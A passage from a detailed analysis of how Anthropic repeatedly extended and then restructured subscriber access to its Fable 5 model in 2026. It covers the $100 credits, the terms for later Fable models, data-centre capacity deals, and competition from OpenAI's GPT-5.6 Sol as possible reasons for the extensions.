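| July 7 | July 7 | July 12 | 4 to 18 hours | First | Second |
| July 12 | July 12 | July 19 | About 14 hours | Second | Third |

It is better to count two extensions, on July 7 and July 12, because an extension normally continues an offer on the same terms. The July 1 offer had a cap and covered fewer Enterprise seats than the June offer, which had already ended by June 30, with the model offline.

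Still, it is fair to say that Anthropic gave subscribers a new end date three times. By then, subscribers trying to plan around Fable 5 had been given four dates in five weeks: June 22, July 7, July 12 and July 19.

### From the deadline to the renewals

On July 7, subscribers had objected mainly that they would lose a model they thought their fee should cover. That complaint continued after July 12. Android Authority compared the planned cutoff to paying for Amazon Prime Video and finding that the film you want costs extra. People now also complained about how Anthropic kept postponing the cutoff.

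According to The Free Press Journal, users broadly welcomed the extra week, but several on X criticised the series of short renewals announced at short notice. One widely shared reaction was to thank Anthropic for the access and ask why it did not include Fable 5 in the plans permanently. Arkolith found the same request in the replies to the announcement.

The software developer Vincent Schmalbach had a similar reaction. In *Anthropic Moved the Fable Deadline Again*, he called the model "awesome" and the extension good news, but complained that "a rolling support-page deadline is not a strategy." Willison also wanted Anthropic to make access permanent, and thought the uncertainty was sending users to OpenAI.

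These people wanted Fable 5 in their plans permanently, which would have committed Anthropic to providing a lot of computing power. Others asked for less. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, said people need stated conditions to plan. Another user would have accepted a date that Anthropic said in advance it might extend. Anthropic could have met either request without keeping the model in the plans any longer.

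Some people also said they lost sleep because of the repeated deadlines, trying to use Fable 5 before it went away. The five-hour limit helps explain why, since unused allowance from one five-hour session does not carry over to the next. Someone awake for 16 hours can fit in about three full sessions, and can add a fourth by staying up late or waking to start another task. The accounts don't show how common this was, but sleeping less does let people use Fable 5 more when the end date is close and they have some of their weekly share left.

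On Sunday, before the announcement, a group of developers and other heavy users discussed the approaching cutoff on X. Arkolith reported that some planned to cancel or ask for refunds, and that others meant to move work to Cursor, a coding tool, or to xAI's model Grok. The extension came too late to save anyone who had already switched the trouble of doing so. Arkolith noted, however, that these were stated plans and that nobody had measured how many customers followed through.

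The short extensions also fit poorly with monthly billing. The second extension raised Fable 5 access in the new month from about three days to about ten for someone who had subscribed on launch day and was due to renew around July 9. Someone who had reasonably let their subscription lapse based on the published end date now had to buy a whole month to get the extra week.

Each postponement also made the next date less believable. Android Authority said that July 19 was the cutoff "as things stand" and that another change would not be surprising. Subscribers who believed the date would hurry, perhaps needlessly if it moved again, while those who expected another extension might put off important work and lose access to the model. By mid-July, the published date was little help in deciding whether to hurry or wait.

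### Was this notice "ahead of time"?

Anthropic technically kept its launch promise about notice with both July extensions. It announced each one before the previous cutoff, and subscribers always had a published end date.

Short notice of an extension also does less harm than short notice of a withdrawal. The late announcement did not cause anyone to lose access on July 12. If Anthropic had given 14 hours' warning that it was ending the offer early, people could have been left partway through a project with no affordable way to finish it on the same model.

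But the promise was meant, Anthropic said, to let users know where things stood, and 14 hours' notice on a Sunday did little to help. At a company that works Monday to Friday, anyone running a Team plan had to prepare for Monday by Friday, July 10. If they turned on usage credits or told colleagues to switch models that day, they did so two days before Anthropic announced that it was unnecessary. The new cutoff was also a Sunday, so the same could happen a week later.

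The notice was also easy to miss. Anthropic announced the change on X and updated its help page. After the July 7 extension, one person in an online discussion was surprised that the company had not sent an email about it. People who follow AI news would have heard within hours, but a subscriber who only uses Claude at work could easily have spent Sunday finishing a job that could have waited.

### The case for short renewals

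The Free Press Journal noted that Anthropic had not publicly explained why it kept extending access for such short periods. The best defence of the short extensions comes from the reason Anthropic gave for staging access in June. In Willison's summary, the company wanted to gauge demand and available computing power before committing to include the model.

A company in that position takes a bigger risk with a longer promise. Suppose Anthropic had been 90% sure of having enough capacity in any one week. If the weeks were independent, it could have been only about 66% sure of having enough for four weeks in a row. But a company that has enough capacity one week will probably have enough the next, so the true figure would be somewhere between 66% and 90%.

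Promising too much access would also be worse than promising too little. If Anthropic promised one week and turned out to have capacity for four, it could renew the offer and annoy some customers. If it promised four weeks and ran short in the second, it would have to withdraw access it had guaranteed, tighten everyone's limits, or let the service slow down, perhaps also for customers who pay by the token. Subscribers who disliked a short-notice extension would have disliked any of those more.

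This defence has some later support. Sood (2026), in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*, reported that Anthropic attributed the phased rollout to unexpectedly high demand. The company had already predicted very high demand in June, so demand must have exceeded even that forecast, which makes its caution understandable.

Weekly renewals were a poor way to improve the forecast, though, because each new deadline distorted demand, as the July 7 cutoff had. The company could learn how its systems handled that demand, which is useful, but not what permanent access would require.

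The defence also explains only the length of each renewal. Uncertainty about August is a good reason to promise a single week in July, but it doesn't explain why subscribers had to wait until the last day to hear about that week. Anthropic may have needed the final days' figures to decide, or it may have changed its mind over the weekend because of a rival's move. Even so, a company that extends access five or seven days at a time could set itself an earlier date for deciding on the next extension.

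### What a conditional promise could have offered

In June, Anthropic promised to extend the window if capacity allowed, but did not tell subscribers by what date they would find out whether it would be extended. Repeating that promise in July would have satisfied the user who wanted a date described as extendable, but subscribers would still have had to guess whether to hurry.

Announcing a date for the decision would have helped more. On July 7, for example, Anthropic could have said that plans would include Fable 5 through July 12, and that it would confirm by noon on Friday, July 10, whether access would continue through July 19. If capacity ran short, the July 12 cutoff would stand. This would have guaranteed no more access than the actual announcement did. Anthropic would have had about two fewer days of usage data before deciding and less freedom to change its mind.

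An announcement on Friday would have given subscribers a working day to prepare. They could have stopped rushing and taken the weekend off if access was being extended, or finished their most important work on Fable 5 and arranged credits or another model for Monday if it wasn't. Confirming the cutoff might have caused a heavier rush over the weekend, a drawback for a company short of computing power, but the July 12 date was already public and people were already rushing to beat it.

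Publishing the condition in detail would have been harder, because a threshold for available capacity could have shown competitors how much computing power Anthropic had. For planning, a reliable decision date would also have been more useful to subscribers than a condition only the company could observe, because they could easily have checked whether an announcement arrived by Friday noon.

Anthropic could also have guaranteed a smaller share for longer, such as 25% of the weekly limit for four weeks, with more in any week when it had spare capacity. If the weekly limit is 100 units, a subscriber who used the whole share would have received 100 units, the same as in two weeks at 50%. The longer guarantee would probably have cost Anthropic more overall, because a subscriber who needs only 20 units a week would have used 80 over four weeks instead of 40 over two. But people who wanted Fable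 5 for an occasional hard problem could have counted on it for a month, and would have had no reason to save those problems for a Sunday night.

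## The July 20 terms and what later models inherited

Two days before the July 19 cutoff, Anthropic announced on X what would follow. The post went up at about 7:14 p.m. Pacific time on Friday, July 17, judging by its ID. Some reports date it July 18 because it was already Saturday in Europe and Asia.

Subscribers had about 53 hours' notice, compared with 14 hours for the previous change. But the news came after the US working week had ended, and the new terms began on Monday, so anyone running a Team plan there again had only a weekend to prepare.

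From July 20, Max plans and premium Team seats would keep Fable 5 under the half-limit cap, with no end date. Pro plans and standard Team seats would move to usage credits, with a one-time $100 credit from Anthropic. The post mentioned only Max, Pro and Team, but Anthropic's help page also included premium seats on the older, seat-based Enterprise plans. People with standard seats on those plans already had to use credits, so nothing changed for them.

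Anthropic's help page now described Fable 5 as a standard part of only the more expensive plans. The last stage of the rollout excluded Pro subscribers, including those who had waited for it since June.

### Claiming and spending the $100 credit

Anthropic gave the credit to anyone who had a monthly or annual Pro plan, or a Team plan with standard seats, at 11:59 p.m. Pacific on July 19. Free trials did not count, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*. Under those terms, someone who read the news on Friday night could have paid $20 for a month of Pro and received $100 of credit. People who had let a subscription lapse earlier in July, trusting one of the published cutoffs, had to resubscribe by Sunday night to get the credit.

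Subscribers had to claim the credit. Anthropic began offering it gradually on July 20 and stopped accepting claims at the end of August 2. To claim it, a Pro subscriber clicked a prompt in Claude and added a payment method if the account had none. Claiming also turned on usage credits for the account, though Anthropic charged nothing unless the subscriber bought more.

Subscribers who had already turned on auto-reload, which tops up the balance automatically, needed to be more careful because Anthropic charged usage to the free credit first and then to the paid balance without a separate message. Someone who left Fable 5 working on a long task could pass from free to paid use without noticing.

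Any unused credit expired on September 17. Anthropic described this as a 60-day period, but it started on July 20 for everyone, so a subscriber who claimed the credit on the last evening had only 46 days to use it.

The programming tasks described earlier would have cost $3 each, so the credit would have covered 33 of them. A Pro subscriber who ran one every weekday from July 20 would have used up the credit on September 2. If half the input came from the cache, each task would have cost $2.10 and the credit would have covered 47, enough for one every weekday until it expired.

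The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* predicted that the $100 credit would not last long. At Willison's launch-day rate of use, it would have run out in less than a day, but a subscriber who saved the model for about four such tasks a week could have made the credit last almost to September 17.

The credit also worked on other models. A Pro subscriber who had reached a plan limit could spend it on Opus 4.8, where it would cover about 66 tasks of the same size.

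Teams received a $100 credit for each standard seat they had bought, up to $2,500 per organisation, which they reached at 25 seats. The credit came to $50 a seat for a team with 50 standard seats and $25 a seat, or about eight tasks, for a team with 100.

Anthropic pooled a team's credit into one balance for all members. Only an owner of the account could claim it, and ordinary members did not see the offer. If no owner claimed it within those two weeks, the team received no credit.

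### Reported as permanent and as a cut

In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) welcomed the announcement and credited competition from OpenAI for it. He later added a note that the $20 plan would still not include the model. Sood also welcomed the change, because subscribers would finally know what their plan included.

The Decoder reported the same announcement as a reduction. It wrote that regular limits would fall by 33% on July 20, that Fable 5 would get only half of what remained, and that Pro and Team Standard subscribers "effectively lose access". The News International's *Anthropic ends temporary Claude Fable 5 rollout, updates subscription access* (2026) made the same point about the limits in milder terms.

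These reports differ mainly in what they compare the new terms with. Anthropic had published a plan to remove Fable 5 from every subscription after July 19. Compared with that plan, Max subscribers gained the model indefinitely and Pro subscribers gained $100. Compared with the week before, Max subscribers kept what they had and Pro subscribers lost their included access.

Anthropic added to the confusion by announcing that Max and Team Premium would include the model "at 50% of limits" without mentioning that the same cap had applied since July 1. Readers who had not followed the earlier changes could easily take the 50% for a new restriction. Sood described it as about half of the model's "normal usage limits", but Fable 5 had no such limits of its own.

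"Permanent" was Willison's word. Anthropic had only stopped giving an end date and could still change the terms. In early December, the same plans still included Fable 5 under the same cap, so his description has held up.

### The Claude Code bonus

The claim of a 33% cut came from the Claude Code bonus, which was due to end on the same night as the included access. Without the bonus, a programmer's weekly limit would fall by one third, from 150 units to the standard 100, and half of that limit would fall by the same proportion, from 75 to 50.

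The Decoder overstated how many users this cut affected. People who used Claude only on the web or in Cowork never had the extra 50 units to lose. The "regular" limits were also the ones that would remain after the temporary increase ended.

The cut did not come in July, because Anthropic later extended the bonus through August 31. The News International reported that the bonus had ended, but it published its article at 11:58 p.m. Pacific on July 19, about a minute before the scheduled end. It must have relied on the date Anthropic had put on its help page a week earlier.

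The two outlets also assumed that Anthropic had been calculating Fable 5's half from the raised limit, but Anthropic did not say so in its terms for the bonus. If the half came from the standard limit, ending the bonus would not have reduced the Fable 5 allowance.

| Units a week in Claude Code | With the bonus, half of the raised limit | With the bonus, half of the standard limit | Without the bonus |
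|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly limit for all models | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| Most that Fable 5 could use | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Left for other models after that | 75 | 100 | 50 |

Under either calculation, a programmer who used the full Fable 5 share would have lost 50 units in total. The dispute is over whether half of that loss would have come from Fable 5 or all of it would have come from the other models.

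The bonus terms barred combining the bonus with other offers, and included access to Fable 5 was a promotion until July 19. This was one argument for the lower figure. On July 20, access became an ordinary part of the Max plan, so for Max subscribers the rule against combining offers was no longer a reason to leave Fable 5 out of the raised limit.

If the bonus did end on August 31, the drop of a third took effect for programmers six weeks later than The Decoder had reported, and one day before Anthropic released the next Fable model.

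### Max subscribers

Max subscribers could use the same amount of Fable 5 on July 20 as on July 19, but the deadlines were gone, so they no longer had to decide each week whether to rush. Anyone choosing between a monthly and a longer Claude subscription now knew what the fee covered.

July 20 was also the day when someone who used only Fable 5, at an even pace, reached the amount of use Anthropic had offered in June. For Max subscribers, any use after that was beyond what Anthropic had offered at launch.

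Willison, who was paying for the $100 plan, was glad to stop worrying about what he called "the Fablepocalypse". Sood thought the certainty might be worth as much to subscribers as the model itself. That seems more plausible for people who had been planning their weekends around the cutoff than for those who had used Fable 5 only occasionally and had not followed the dates.

Max subscribers still had less access to Fable 5 than in the first days of June, when they could use their whole weekly limit on it. A subscriber paying $200 a month who wanted to use the best model for everything had to buy credits for the second half of the week's work, at the same rates as someone paying $20.

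### Pro subscribers

Pro subscribers kept their weekly limit, but could now use it only on other models. If Fable 5 uses up the allowance twice as fast as Opus 4.8, the 50 units that had gone to Fable 5 now covered twice as many tokens on Opus. But these subscribers lost the stronger model for the jobs that needed it.

How badly Anthropic treated these subscribers depends on which of its June statements they had relied on. By July 19, even those who used only Fable 5 could have had nearly as much of it as the two-week launch offer allowed. With the additional $100, few got less than Anthropic had offered for June. But Anthropic had also told them it hoped to return Fable 5 to the plans permanently, and it did not do that for them.

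Until it ran out, the $100 credit may have been more useful to some subscribers than the included access. Someone whose Pro allowance had been too small for Fable 5 to complete a single job could now use the credit to finish it.

After that, a Pro subscriber could pay for each task with credits or move up to Max for another $80 a month. Eighty dollars buys about 27 of the $3 tasks, so the upgrade made sense for someone who ran more than one every working day, provided that half of Max's weekly limit covered them. It could also suit anyone who often ran out of allowance on the other models. Credits were much cheaper for someone with only a few hard problems a month.

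Sood wrote that Pro and Team Standard subscribers "aren't being left behind", while The Decoder said they had effectively lost access. Sood's description fits the first two months for subscribers who claimed the credit and did not spend it quickly. By September 18 at the latest, anyone unwilling to pay more than $20 a month had effectively lost access, as The Decoder had said.

### Standard seats on Team plans

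Standard Team seat holders, like Pro subscribers, lost Fable 5 from their allowance, but they had less control over what replaced it. The account owner decided whether to claim the credit and, later, whether to keep usage credits on. Members might have known only that Fable 5 was no longer included.

Team members could share the credit of $100 per seat, unlike their weekly allowances. This helped teams in which a few people needed the model. In a team of ten, one programmer doing the hardest work could in principle have spent the whole $1,000. One careless user could also have emptied the balance, in a little over nine days at Willison's launch-day rate.

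A team could also replace a standard seat with a premium one for an extra $100 a month, or $80 with annual billing. That made sense for one or two heavy users. Colleagues on the same Team plan could then have different terms for Fable 5, since premium users could start a task within their allowance while standard users paid from the first token.

### Fable 5.1 on the same terms

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on Tuesday, September 1, and kept the base price at $10 and $50 per million tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. The July 20 terms applied from the first day, and Anthropic did not repeat its June approach of including the model in every plan for a while and then removing it. Anthropic covered both models in one help article and wrote that they worked the same way on each plan.

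For Pro subscribers, the model appeared in the menu with a "New" badge but cost extra to use. Notebookcheck's *Claude Fable 5.1 is not included in your Pro subscription* reported this the day after the release. Anthropic offered no new credit, but the July credit worked on any model and did not expire until September 17, so Pro subscribers with some left could spend it on Fable 5.1 for just over two weeks.

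Max subscribers saw a notice that their plan included Fable 5.1 for up to half of their allowance. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 shared that half, so someone who had already used 50 units on Fable 5 that week would have had to wait for the reset or pay to try Fable 5.1.

Anthropic also cut the price of reading cached text by 75%, to $0.25 per million tokens. The cut did not change subscribers' monthly fee or affect use within a Max plan's allowance. But Anthropic bills usage credits at API rates, so Pro subscribers who paid for Fable 5.1 with credits should have benefited, although Notebookcheck reported that the saving applied only to developers.

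The saving was only about seven cents on the $3 task with half its input cached, but it was much larger for long sessions in which the model reread the same material many times. If nearly all of the 78.2 million tokens in Willison's $99 session in June were cached text, the September rate would have cut the cost to about $41.

The new model's default settings also affected how long an allowance lasted. Notebookcheck found that Fable 5.1 defaulted to high effort in Claude Code but to medium effort on the web and in Cowork. Lower effort uses fewer tokens and produces less thorough answers. A Max subscriber who kept the default on the web would therefore have used up the Fable share more slowly than at high effort, and may not have known that a higher setting was available.

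Fable 5.1 also handed fewer requests over to other models. Anthropic told customers to expect the safety filters to intervene about 60% less often per Claude Code session. For harmless questions about biology and medicine, it said they would intervene 85% less often than at the launch of Fable 5. This helped people who had complained in July that the model kept switching to Opus, whether their plan included Fable 5.1 or they paid by the token.

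### Fable 5.2 and the Ultra plan

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 and lowered the price by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The task that cost $3 on Fable 5 would cost $2.40 on Fable 5.2 if it took the same number of tokens.

By then, Anthropic had added the Ultra plan above Max. Ultra also included Fable models, with the same half-limit cap. The rest of the division did not change.

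| | Fable 5, from July 20 | Fable 5.1, from September 1 | Fable 5.2, from November 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max and premium seats | Included, up to half of the weekly limit | Same | Same |
| Ultra | Plan not yet available | Plan not yet available at launch | Included, up to half of the weekly limit |
| Pro and standard Team seats | Usage credits | Usage credits | Usage credits, after one included week |
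| Help with the change | $100 credit | None | One Fable reset |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $10 and $50 | $10 and $50 | $8 and $40 |
| Cost of the example task | $3 | $3 | $2.40 |

The cap is the same percentage on every plan that includes Fable models, so larger plans allow more Fable use. Anthropic now gives Max five times Pro's usage per week as well as per five hours. If Pro's weekly limit is 100 units, Max's is 500, and a Max subscriber can use 250 of them on Fable models. In July, when Pro still included Fable 5, a Pro subscriber could use 50 units on it.

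Max cost $80 a month more than Pro. At the lower price, that $80 would buy enough credits for about 33 of the example tasks, up from 27, so fewer Pro subscribers had a reason to upgrade for Fable alone.

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the model as available to Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise users. All of them can select it, but Pro subscribers have to pay more than the subscription fee to use it, which they have to read the help page to learn. For Enterprise customers, an administrator also had to turn the new model on. If nobody did, Anthropic added it after seven days for staff who already had access to a Fable model, unless an administrator opted out.

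Pro subscribers had also been getting better models as part of their subscription. In September, their allowance covered Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8. By November, Anthropic was recommending starting with the newer Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of programming by AI agents, Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1 and 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

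If Pro includes Opus 5.5 as it included Opus 5, a Pro subscriber who refused to pay extra for Fable 5.1 in September had a stronger coding model about two months later at no extra charge. In that case, the July 20 division left Pro subscribers without the newest model, but this was less of a disadvantage over time than it first seemed.

### The November launch offers

As a launch offer for Fable 5.2, Anthropic included all three Fable models in Pro plans and standard Team seats for one week, for up to half of their weekly limit, according to its German help page *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote*. The July 1 offer had the same length and cap.

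They also received one "Fable reset", which they could use at any time before it expired. It restored whatever part of the weekly limit they had spent on Fable models and completely refilled the five-hour limit. Use of other models still counted toward the weekly limit. In Anthropic's example, a subscriber had used 80% of the weekly limit, 50 points of it on Fable models and 30 on others, and the reset lowered the total to 30%.

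With the reset, a Pro subscriber could use 50 units on Fable models, get them back and use another 50. The weekly total of 100 units matched what the June offer had allowed before Anthropic introduced the cap. Another 50 units remained for other models.

Max and Ultra plans and premium seats already included Fable models, so Anthropic gave their users only resets. Customers of less than six months got one reset, those of six to 12 months got two, and those of longer standing got three. A subscriber with three resets could use up to 200 units on Fable models in a single week, equal to the whole two-week offer in June.

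Anthropic counted seniority from the customer's first paid invoice, so people who cancelled and came back kept theirs, including those who had left during the suspension or before one of the July cutoffs. On Team and Enterprise plans, the count began with the organisation's first invoice, so a new employee could receive three resets in the first month. Anthropic excluded standard seats on the older Enterprise plans, as it had from the July credit.

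The first July extension did not help people whose weekly reset came too late. In November, Max subscribers could avoid that problem by using a reset on whatever day their share ran out. Anthropic limited the resets to subscribers whose paid billing had begun before 10 a.m. Pacific on November 9, so nobody could sign up after seeing the announcement just to get the extra use.

Anthropic limited the included access for Pro to one week and set an expiry date for the resets. It is unclear whether Anthropic later changed either deadline. In early December, its main help page on Fable models still advertised extra use "for a limited time", which could mean only that some resets had not yet expired.

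## Why Anthropic kept moving the date

Anthropic moved the Fable 5 cutoff twice in July before giving a reason. On July 17, when it announced the terms that would apply from July 20, it said that demand had been hard to predict, so it had introduced the model to subscribers in stages and extended access as it secured more capacity.

By then, other explanations were circulating. Android Authority attributed the extensions to user complaints, Willison attributed them to competition from OpenAI, and some subscribers suspected Anthropic wanted publicity or more sales of usage credits. Anthropic has not published an account of how it made the decisions, so outsiders can only compare these explanations with the dates, the terms and what the company could have known at the time.

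### Did new capacity arrive in time?

Anthropic announced the July 7 cutoff on June 30. If capacity explains the first extension, Anthropic must have found within a week that it had more computing power or less demand than it had planned for. Sood reported that demand was higher than Anthropic had expected. That would have been a reason to end the offer on time, so Anthropic's explanation depends on the extra computing power.

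Anthropic had signed many deals by then, but few could have helped in July. The table draws on Converge Digest's *AMD Lands 2 GW Anthropic Deployment*, which lists the year's agreements, and on the reports discussed below. Data centre operators measure size by electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 MW.

| Supplier or site | Announced or reported | Size | When Anthropic could use it |
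|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Broadcom | April 6 | 5 GW | From 2027 |
| Amazon | April 20 | Up to 5 GW | Some by the end of June, nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |
| SpaceX, Colossus 1 | May 6 | More than 300 MW | By early June |
| SpaceX, Colossus 2 | May 20 | Anthropic's share unknown | During June |
| Lake Mariner, third building | No separate announcement | About 42 MW | Probably by the end of May |
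| TeraWulf, Kentucky | July 6 | 401 MW | From the second half of 2027 |
| Meta | July 17, talks only | About $10 billion | No agreement yet |
| AMD | July 22 | Up to 2 GW | From the first half of 2027 |

The SpaceX capacity fits Anthropic's explanation best. When Anthropic announced the Colossus 1 deal, it said the data centre's more than 220,000 Nvidia chips would "directly improve capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers". On May 20, Anthropic's Tom Brown wrote that the company would also scale up on newer chips at Colossus 2 throughout June, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*.

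According to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity grew. This suggests that Anthropic expected the full capacity by about July 1, the day Fable 5 came back.

Colossus 2 grew quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, cooling equipment and company filings. Its *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates the site's power at 490 MW on April 6 and 946 MW on June 15. But SpaceX and the coding company Cursor also use the site, and SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model there, so it is unclear how much of the new power went to Anthropic.

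Two smaller additions may also have helped. In April, Anthropic said that Amazon would bring more of its Trainium2 chips online in the first half of the year, but did not say how many. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026) lists a building in New York state that Anthropic probably uses and that was operating by May 31, though that date is uncertain because it comes from a schedule the site's owner gave in February. The next building there was not due until October.

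Anthropic therefore probably had more computing power in July than when it launched Fable 5. That supports its general account but does not explain the timing. The company knew the SpaceX schedule when it set the July 7 cutoff, and it still gave subscribers a shorter window than in June, with a cap. No known source of capacity came online between June 30 and July 7, or between the first extension and the second.

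A new data centre can take time to run reliably, so Anthropic may have learned only in July how much of the SpaceX capacity it could count on. It also learned more about demand in the first week of July. In June it had seen about four days of use without a cap, and the half-limit cap may have reduced demand more than it expected. Either development would make the July 17 explanation accurate without any new deal.

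### Deals that came too late

On July 6, the day before the first extension, TeraWulf announced that Anthropic would lease a data centre in Kentucky for 20 years at a cost of $19 billion. The site could not have served anyone that summer, because its first part would not open until the second half of 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026). TeraWulf's chief executive said the announcement came when it did because the paperwork had been completed.

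The AMD deal also came too late. AMD (2026) announced it on July 22, two days after Anthropic had put Fable 5 in the more expensive plans, and the first chips were not due until 2027.

The New York Times reported on July 17, the day of Anthropic's announcement, that the company was discussing leasing compute from Meta. TNW's *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* described the talks as very preliminary. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised the idea in June and that the deal would cover two years but could still fall through. Meta therefore supplied no compute for the July extensions, although the prospect of a deal could have made Anthropic more comfortable including Fable 5 with no end date.

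Such a lease might have been fairly small. *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) puts the price of this kind of short-notice capacity at about $50 billion a year per gigawatt. At that price, $10 billion over two years would rent 100 MW, about a third of what Colossus 1 provides.

The same analysis, by staff at the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives better evidence that the shortage was real. It found that SpaceX was charging Anthropic about three times as much per megawatt as other suppliers charged their customers. Either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, which may account for part of the premium. Even so, a company with plenty of spare capacity would have little reason to pay that much, or to approach a competitor for more capacity.

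However, in mid-July Anthropic extended the Claude Code bonus and reset subscribers' rate limits, both of which gave subscribers more use for the same fee. Either the company had more computing capacity by then, or it had a reason to use scarce capacity on subscribers.

### Complaints from subscribers

Complaints are one possible reason, and the one Sharma gave for the first extension. But the fact that complaints came first is weak evidence that they caused the extensions. People complain most about losing something just before they lose it, so almost any last-minute extension will follow complaints. The sequence would have looked the same if Anthropic had found spare capacity on July 7 and never read a complaint.

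A better test is whether Anthropic changed the things people were complaining about. Many subscribers wanted permanent access, and others wanted more notice or a reset of their limits. Anthropic could easily have given earlier notice, but it waited until the last day, July 12, to announce another short extension. The reset gave people something they had asked for, but OpenAI was offering its own customers a reset the same weekend.

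Anthropic gave more notice on July 17. It also acknowledged users' frustration that day, but it could have done so regardless of why it moved the dates.

Complaints may still have influenced the decision by raising the threat of cancellations. But a company takes that threat more seriously when its customers have alternatives, and until July 9, most people who wanted a model as strong as Fable 5 had no obvious one.

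### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced Sol, the strongest of its three GPT-5.6 models, on June 26, eleven days before Anthropic's first extension. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that OpenAI would release the model to everyone "in the coming weeks". At the US government's request, OpenAI initially gave access only to a small group of partners. It released Sol to everyone on July 9 and included it in its $20 subscription.

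Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. The programming task that cost $3 on Fable 5 would cost $1.60 on Sol, just over half as much, if it took the same number of tokens. The Decoder put Sol's cost at a third of Fable 5's, which for this task would require Sol to use about 38% fewer tokens. This is possible, since The Free Press Journal also reported that Sol cost substantially less per task.

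Reviewers disagreed about whether Sol was as good as Fable. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that some testers thought Fable had more raw intelligence but found GPT-5.6 more reliable for ordinary tasks. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reported that the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto generally preferred Sol, while a reviewer at the media company Every still gave Fable the jobs she wanted to hand off completely.

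Willison had early access to Sol and called it "very competent", but he did not find it better than Fable at complex coding. He also pointed out that Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, while Sol scored 64.6%. The day before he wrote this, OpenAI published an audit estimating that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken. The audit weakens the comparison but doesn't show that Sol was as good as Fable.

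But Sol could threaten Anthropic's subscriptions without beating Fable 5. If Anthropic had removed Fable 5 from its plans, subscribers would have compared Sol with Opus 4.8, the best model their fee still covered, and Anthropic would have had the weaker subscription despite having the stronger model.

### Willison's argument

In his July 12 post, Willison (2026) attributed the second extension to Sol being "clearly a Fable/Mythos class model". He accepted that Anthropic had originally limited access because it was short of computing power. But OpenAI seemed confident it would not need similar restrictions, and he thought Anthropic should now make access to Fable 5 permanent.

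He quoted a post from the same morning by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI as evidence of the company's confidence. Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI was temporarily removing the five-hour limit from its Plus, Business and Pro plans and resetting everyone's usage. It was also making Sol more efficient, so that tasks would use less of a customer's allowance. He reported six million active users.

The reset and the efficiency improvements gave people more use over a week, which removing the five-hour limit did not do by itself. Anthropic made similar concessions at about the same time, with its own reset and an extension of the Claude Code bonus. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI staff commented pointedly on Anthropic's reset, so OpenAI, at least, was watching its competitor closely.

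On July 18, Willison went further and wrote that competition had made the plan to remove Fable 5 "untenable". He gave most of the credit to Sol and perhaps a little to Kimi 3, a Chinese model. He also wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training new models to free enough chips for subscribers.

Anthropic partly chooses how much capacity subscribers get, because it also uses its chips to train models and serve business customers. If it moved some chips from training to serving Fable 5 because of Sol, it could truthfully say that it had found more capacity, even though competition was the reason for the extension. There is no public evidence that it did this.

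The Decoder's *Anthropic extends free Fable 5 access for subscribers* also called the second extension a likely response to price pressure. Neither Willison nor The Decoder cited anyone at Anthropic, so both inferred the motive from the timing. The inference is reasonable for July 12, because Sol had been available for three days and extending the Claude Code bonus makes more sense for a company trying to keep programmers than for one trying only to save computing power.

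### Why July 7 is harder to explain

The first extension came two days before Sol's release, so Anthropic could have been anticipating that customers would leave for Sol, but it could not have been reacting to their departure. OpenAI had said the release was weeks away at most, and people on X had spent the weekend of July 4 talking up the model, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026).

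Axios wrote on July 8 that excitement had surged overnight after OpenAI announced Sol's release date. Anthropic had extended access by the evening of July 7, so it may not yet have known the exact day. If it had learned or guessed the date, July 12 was a sensible choice, because subscribers would still have Fable 5 when Sol came out and for three days afterwards. July 12 was also a Sunday, one day before the Claude Code bonus was due to end, and Anthropic may have chosen it for those reasons alone.

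The timing also weakens this explanation. Anthropic set the July 7 cutoff four days after OpenAI's preview, so it already knew Sol was coming and could have chosen a later date from the start. Competition explains the change only if the threat seemed more urgent a week later, perhaps because early testers were enthusiastic or because the government was about to clear the release.

In *Fable 5 promotion extended, GPT-5.6 on the way*, published on July 8, Techzine did not yet expect GPT-5.6 to match Fable 5's quality. It instead linked Fable 5's future availability to Anthropic's computing capacity, and suggested that the company had to be careful because business customers tolerate downtime less well than consumer chatbot users do.

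Sol is therefore a weaker explanation for July 7 than for July 12. Spare capacity or lower demand than expected could have justified five more days. Anthropic may also not have wanted to take away its best model in the week a competitor released Sol, even if it did not think Sol was as good.

### Publicity and usage credits

Some users suspected that Anthropic kept announcing cutoffs and then moving them as a marketing device. They thought it wanted either to keep people talking about Fable 5 or to make subscribers dependent on the model so that they would then pay for credits.

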